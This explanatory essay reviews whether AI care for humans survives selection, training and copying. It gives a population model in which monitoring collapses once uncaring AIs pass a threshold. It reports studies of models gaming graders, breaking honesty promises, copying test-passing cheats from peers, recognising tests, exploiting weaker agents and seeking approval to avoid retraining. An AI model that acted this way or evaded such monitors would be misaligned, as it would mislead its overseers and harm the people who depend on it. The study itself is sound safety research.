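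*Giardia*, a gut parasite that makes people ill, keeps shrunken remnants of mitochondria. They release no energy but still help to build iron-sulfur clusters, and they survived because nothing else in the cell could do that job. Humans who kept a single indispensable role might likewise survive but lose most of what they have now.

Once a cell had a substitute for the mitochondrion, it could lose the mitochondrion and still survive and reproduce at least as well as a cell that kept it. A cell can't make decisions, care about its parts or feel bound by a rule, so there was no other reason for the mitochondrion to be kept when it stopped being useful. The relationship was purely an exchange, so it can't show whether care would have made a difference. It resembles the human case only to the extent that competition determines which AI systems spread, whatever those systems want.

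### Farm animals and pets

Mohseni describes domestication as a relationship that benefits both partners but gives one of them a large say over the other's care and reproduction. Chickens have done well out of it in numbers, with over 20 billion alive at any time, far more than any wild bird, though most live only for weeks. People need chickens as a species, but that doesn't protect individual chickens that are no longer useful. Farmers usually kill laying hens within about two years, when they start to lay fewer eggs. Male chicks of the laying breeds are useless to egg farmers from birth, and hatcheries kill billions of them every year, mostly within a day of hatching.

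Pets are the most hopeful case. People once kept dogs to herd, hunt or guard, but most pet dogs now do none of these things. Their owners still feed them, and many pay large vet's bills for a dog that is old, deaf and nearly blind. People now keep hundreds of millions of animals out of affection rather than for their usefulness, which shows that a much stronger party can go on supporting a weaker one that does no work and cannot punish neglect.

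Pets still offer company, so they have not quite stopped contributing. People have also spent thousands of years breeding dogs to be easy to love. Wolves were not bred this way, and people wiped them out across much of Europe and the United States, largely because they killed livestock. Dogs now outnumber wolves by more than a thousand to one. People do not extend this affection to all animals with similar abilities, and many who would never hurt a dog eat pigs.

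The owner of even a much-loved dog decides whether it may have puppies, where it lives and, if it falls ill, when it dies. Some breeds, such as pugs, have trouble breathing because people have bred them to have flat faces. Animal shelters in the United States kill hundreds of thousands of cats and dogs a year, many of them healthy, because nobody has adopted them.

An AI that cared about humans as owners care about pets might keep people safe and well fed. It might also decide how many people there should be and breed them over generations to be more agreeable. Mohseni argues that those who hope for a lasting partnership with AI want to avoid this kind of treatment.

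## Whether an AI's care survives training, copying and competition

Developers retrain AI systems, run many copies of them at once and replace them within months. A son can also come to care less about his mother, but he is only one person, whereas an AI that stopped caring about people could be copied many times. Even if one AI cares about people, they are safe only if its successors care too, including any that spread because they are cheaper or grow faster. For now, people decide which AIs to copy, much as they decide which dogs to breed.

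### When uncaring AIs spread

Mohseni models a population with two kinds of AI. Caring AIs leave humans a share x_a of the resources they control, and uncaring ones leave them nothing. Each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps, like a firm that reinvests its profits. Caring AIs keep 1 − x_a. Uncaring AIs would keep everything, but monitors catch each one with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − σq. Mohseni calls this loss a sanction, and counts it as one whether it comes from a monitor, from a developer who retires the model or from customers who leave. Uncaring AIs spread if

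1 − σq > 1 − x_a, which means σq < x_a.

Suppose that in each round, caring AIs give humans a fifth of their resources, and an uncaring AI loses half of its own if monitors catch it. If monitors catch 60% of them, uncaring AIs lose an average of 0.5 × 60% = 30% of their resources. Caring AIs give up only 20%, so uncaring AIs don't gain on them. If monitors catch 30%, the average loss is 15%, and uncaring AIs keep 0.85 for every 0.8 that caring AIs keep, an advantage of about 6% a round. Starting from 1% of all resources, uncaring AIs would own half after 76 rounds, or after 21 without monitors.

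Generous AIs therefore need more protection than stingy ones. With the same penalty, monitors could protect caring AIs that left humans 5% by catching just over 10% of uncaring AIs, but they would have to catch more than 80% to protect caring AIs that left humans 40%.

The monitors may themselves be AIs from the same population. Mohseni assumes that uncaring ones catch nobody, so detection falls from q_0 to q_0(1 − z) when a fraction z of the population is uncaring. If q_0 is 0.6 and a third of the AIs are uncaring, monitors catch 40%, and the expected loss is exactly the 0.2 that caring costs. The formula for this tipping point is

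z† = 1 − x_a/(σ·q_0) = 1 − 0.2/0.3 = 1/3.

Uncaring AIs die out if they make up less than a third of the population. Above a third, each additional one weakens the monitoring further, and they take over. This could happen even in a population that had policed itself well for years, if one company released a popular uncaring model.

Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. Outside monitors would not start siding with the AIs, but they could still miss more as AIs became more capable and better at hiding things. When Mohseni added selection to the earlier scenario in which AI gradually stops needing people, humans fell below their pre-AI baseline sooner than with a fixed population of AIs, and sooner still when selection was faster. They stayed above it longer if monitoring kept up with capability.

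### One caring AI among many

Mohseni disputes the idea that people need only one powerful AI that cares about them, whatever the others are like, arguing that it fails even if all the AIs care to some degree. Mohseni attributes a version of this idea to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who wrote in 2025 about how humanity might survive AI.

An AI that cares about people is glad when they do well, whoever helps them. Support for people is therefore what economists call a public good, and each AI would rather another provided it. Grown children who all want their mother looked after can similarly each wait for the others to do it. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives nothing until every AI that cares more has given all it has.

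Suppose two AIs each own half of everything, and the more caring one gives humans a fifth of the total every round. After its first gift, it has 30% of the original total and the other AI has 50%. If both then grow at the same rate, the giver starts the second round with 37.5% of the total, the third with about 22% and the fourth with about 2%, which is too little to give a fifth again. Support then depends on the other AI, which cares less. Mohseni proves that if any AI with resources cares too little to leave humans, on its own, more than the share that restores their pre-AI baseline, humans will eventually get no more than that share. A daughter who nurses her mother may also end up poorer than her brother, but this doesn't lead to him replacing her.

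### Breeding AIs on purpose

Both results depend on the assumption that AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Today an AI spreads because a company decides to train it and customers decide to use it. In *The selfish machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare this to domestication. Breeders choose docile animals, and developers can choose AIs with similar traits, so even fierce competition between companies need not produce selfish machines. Boudry and Friederich accept that the danger would be grave if AIs reproduced without human supervision.

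Mohseni answers that the model already includes the breeder, whose choices are one kind of sanction. If a developer shuts down every uncaring AI it finds, σ is 1, and the developer needs to find only a little over a fifth of the uncaring AIs to protect AIs that leave humans a fifth. This standard is much easier to meet than the earlier one, but it holds only while people are able and willing to shut AIs down.

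Companies also have ordinary reasons to keep an existing design. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that a company may have to consult lawyers, engineers, customers and its board before it makes a large change to how its models behave. It may also have built its training around the old design, which billions of conversations have already tested. These reasons would help to preserve a caring design if a company settled on one, but they would preserve a bad design equally well.

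*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes another way in which selection could favour care. If AI systems sometimes fail on a large scale, and people mostly restore the ones that treat them well, care works as insurance. Suppose the ratio of uncaring to caring AIs grows by 25% every round, reaching about nine times its starting value after ten rounds. Then a failure destroys 95% of all AIs, and people rebuild all the caring ones but none of the others. The ratio falls to less than half its starting value. But if the uncaring AIs could repair themselves well enough to lose only half their number, the ratio would still be more than four times its starting value.

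The protection therefore weakens as AI becomes less dependent on humans for repair. The paper adds that even care that survives selection may be too weak to sustain the human population, because the amount that best helps AIs multiply may be less than people need.

Breeders also have to recognise the trait they want. A dog breeder can watch for years how a dog behaves with children. AI developers mostly see how a model behaves in training and tests, so they may be rewarding something that only resembles care.

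### What training rewards

Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is usually another program. Whether kindness becomes more common depends on how it goes together with the score, and biologists have an equation for this. In its simplest form, the Price equation is

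change in a trait's average = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward,

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if attempts with the trait tend to score well and negative if they tend to score badly.

Suppose 20 of a model's 100 attempts show concern for the person it is helping. These score 0.5 on average, perhaps because concern takes time, and the others score 0.6. If each kind of attempt multiplies in proportion to its score, the concerned share falls to about 17% after one round and 4% after ten. If concerned attempts scored 0.7 instead, their share would rise to 54% after ten rounds. The share can change in either direction even if the grader does not score concern itself.

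Real training adjusts a model in more complicated ways, so *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation against a common training method. In a system small enough to calculate exactly, traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and rarer if they correlated negatively, even though the reward did not depend on the traits themselves. Kindness could therefore spread without anyone intending it, or disappear because it happened to go with slower work.

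Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, will favour strategies that work across tasks, such as working out what the grader wants. Gentleness with frightened patients helps a model only on medical tasks, whereas guessing what the grader wants helps on nearly all tasks. A simpler model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same prediction. In that model, reasoning about the grader comes to dominate once training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

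The model's starting point also matters, because training can reward only what a model sometimes does. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, which suggests that developers would do better to instil care before the heaviest reinforcement learning begins. These results are mostly about simplified models, and none of them measures care for people in a frontier AI.

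### Kindness for the grader's sake

When a grader rewards kindness, a model that seeks a high score behaves like a model that cares, just as a son who wants to inherit the house may visit his mother as often as one who loves her. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell such models apart by changing what they believe about the grader.

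Researchers used copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They further trained one version of each copy on invented documents that described the grader as rewarding finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders as preferring honesty. For another version, the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty and the leaders as preferring that the task be finished. Each version then did a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing and keeping an explicit promise to be honest.

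A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. In a separate test, the researchers compared an open OpenAI model with a version deliberately trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards whatever the grader rewarded was 33 points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

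These figures do not describe the o3 that customers used, because OpenAI gives its models safety training before releasing them. But they show that training for ability alone can produce a model whose honesty depends heavily on who is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues point out that some models may seek approval to protect another goal, such as avoiding retraining. Such a model has no reason to satisfy graders who can no longer affect what it cares about. This is the exchange motive again, and it would end at the same point as the son's interest in the will. A model that valued approval for its own sake might still want it, but nobody knows how it would behave with no grader left to please, and it might try to take over the scoring.

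### Whether trained kindness lasts

Developers can also reward good character directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small amount of such training into an otherwise ordinary run at OpenAI. They wrote realistic conversations that tested traits including honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, often with some pressure to behave badly. They then compared the model with one trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing, but without these conversations.

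The model with the extra training did better on 44 of 53 other tests of behaviour such as deception, cheating and harmful advice. A model that practised good conduct only in conversations about health also became less deceptive on other subjects.

Next the researchers tried to undo the effect. When they told both models to play harmful characters, the one with the extra training resisted better. They also trained models to give bad medical advice. The comparison model then behaved much worse outside medicine too. The model that had learned the beneficial traits kept far more of its good behaviour there, though its medical answers were only somewhat more resistant. This last test is weaker evidence than the others because its comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so some of the resistance may have come from reinforcement learning in general, as Jagadeesh and colleagues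 acknowledge.

In an outside attempt to repeat the work, Samyani and Jozdien (*Beneficial Trait RL*, 2026) reproduced the main findings on a small open model from OpenAI but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their artificial conversations were not good enough to improve the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

This is the best evidence so far that developers can make good behaviour fairly durable. The model might just have learned what testers like, although a hostile prompt should easily have made a model behave badly if it simply pleased whoever was giving instructions. But the researchers tested a short attack on one model, whereas in Mohseni's population care is a disadvantage in every round, and even a slight disadvantage eventually removes it.

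### Cheating that spreads between agents

An AI's behaviour can also change without retraining, because agents that work together read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In the basic design, an agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty. The agent could act honestly, by reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed the test, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

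Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. These agents all used one OpenAI model, but accepted cheats also spread among the other OpenAI models and two open ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 cases and reported the fault every time. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models copy cheats more may depend on the task.

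An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. In Mohseni's terms, q was close to 1 but σ was small, since a cheater lost only that one submission. Other agents could also learn a way to pass the test from a rejected cheat.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% cheated after three rounds. In a smaller team experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

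Agents mostly did not carry the habit of cheating beyond the conversation in which they picked it up. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, new agents received only a predecessor's written notes. They were barely more likely to cheat if that predecessor had seen a cheat accepted than if it had not.

Nobody depended on the code in these experiments, so copying a cheat is quite different from abandoning a person. But Mohseni's monitors would work among other AIs, and an AI that saw others neglect people and get away with it might do the same. Uncaring behaviour could then spread by imitation much faster than uncaring models could multiply.

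### How models treat partners who cannot repay them

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept what is left. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) explains that the game is useful for testing AI agents because the recipient cannot refuse or retaliate, so a gift cannot be a bargaining move. The recipient is in much the same position as a mother who has signed over her house.

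Models often give, but how much they give depends on things that should not matter to someone who cared. *Benevolent Dictators?* warns that small changes in wording can significantly affect their decisions. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models divided sums of $5 to $15. Models that reason before answering gave more after the researchers induced sadness in them, as people do, while the results for models that answer directly were less consistent. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two instructions that are identical except that one calls the model a "generous" decision maker and the other a "selfish" one, with $100 to divide. If one word can make an AI generous, the people it supports rely on whoever writes its instructions.

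More reasoning may not make a model kinder. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared models in six games of cooperation and punishment, including a dictator game, and found that those built to reason before answering were less cooperative overall. The models tested are now old, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

Other experiments give the weaker side a little power and test whether the stronger side uses its advantage. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave some models better alternatives or more time before they bargained over a sale. The models largely ignored these advantages. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak, the reverse of what bargaining theory predicts. This was probably not kindness, since the models seem not to have understood how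 strong they were.

A model that bargains better can take advantage of a weaker one without any such hint. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) had models bargain for several rounds over how to divide a sum. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the proposals to GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, it took an average of 83.35 and left its partner much less. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gave some agents more power than others over shared resources, and its case studies include agents exploiting that power and misrepresenting information.

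The weaker party can also lose badly because it is too trusting. *When Agents Lie* (2026) used a game in which diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order something expensive at the others' cost. A lone agent running Meta's Llama earned 0.02 among Claude agents that earned 2.62. The paper attributes this to a mismatch in how the models communicated. Llama took the Claude agents' announcements of what they would do as promises and complied with them, but the Claude agents did not. A lone Claude agent among OpenAI's models earned the same amount as they did. People who rely on AI systems' own accounts of what they are doing could make Llama's mistake.

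### Testing an AI that still needs people

None of these experiments tested an AI that did not depend on humans. People built the models, supplied their computing power and could retrain or delete them afterwards, and telling a model that its partner was powerless did not change that.

The models in the dictator games also gave up nothing they could have used for another goal, because the money was imaginary. If being generous means giving up more as an AI grows more capable, the AI might pass every test in which it gives up little and still fail later. Researchers could make the model give up more by letting it spend a limited computing budget either on its own task or on helping someone. Even then, the people running the experiment would decide what counted as success.

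Models may also recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, sometimes took a conflict between a user's wishes and a grader's to be a trap, and sided with the user for that reason. A model that gives half its money to a stranger could likewise be doing what it expects researchers to want.

Their method suggests a better experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents describing a world where people can still retrain it, and another on documents describing a world where nobody can. If both copies kept helping people who had nothing to offer, fear of retraining would be an unlikely reason.

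Such an experiment would still test only what a model does when it mistakenly believes it is free. It could not show what the model's successors would do after many rounds of copying in which people no longer chose which copies survived. Testing that directly would require developers to give up control of the AIs, and they might not be able to regain it if the results were bad.
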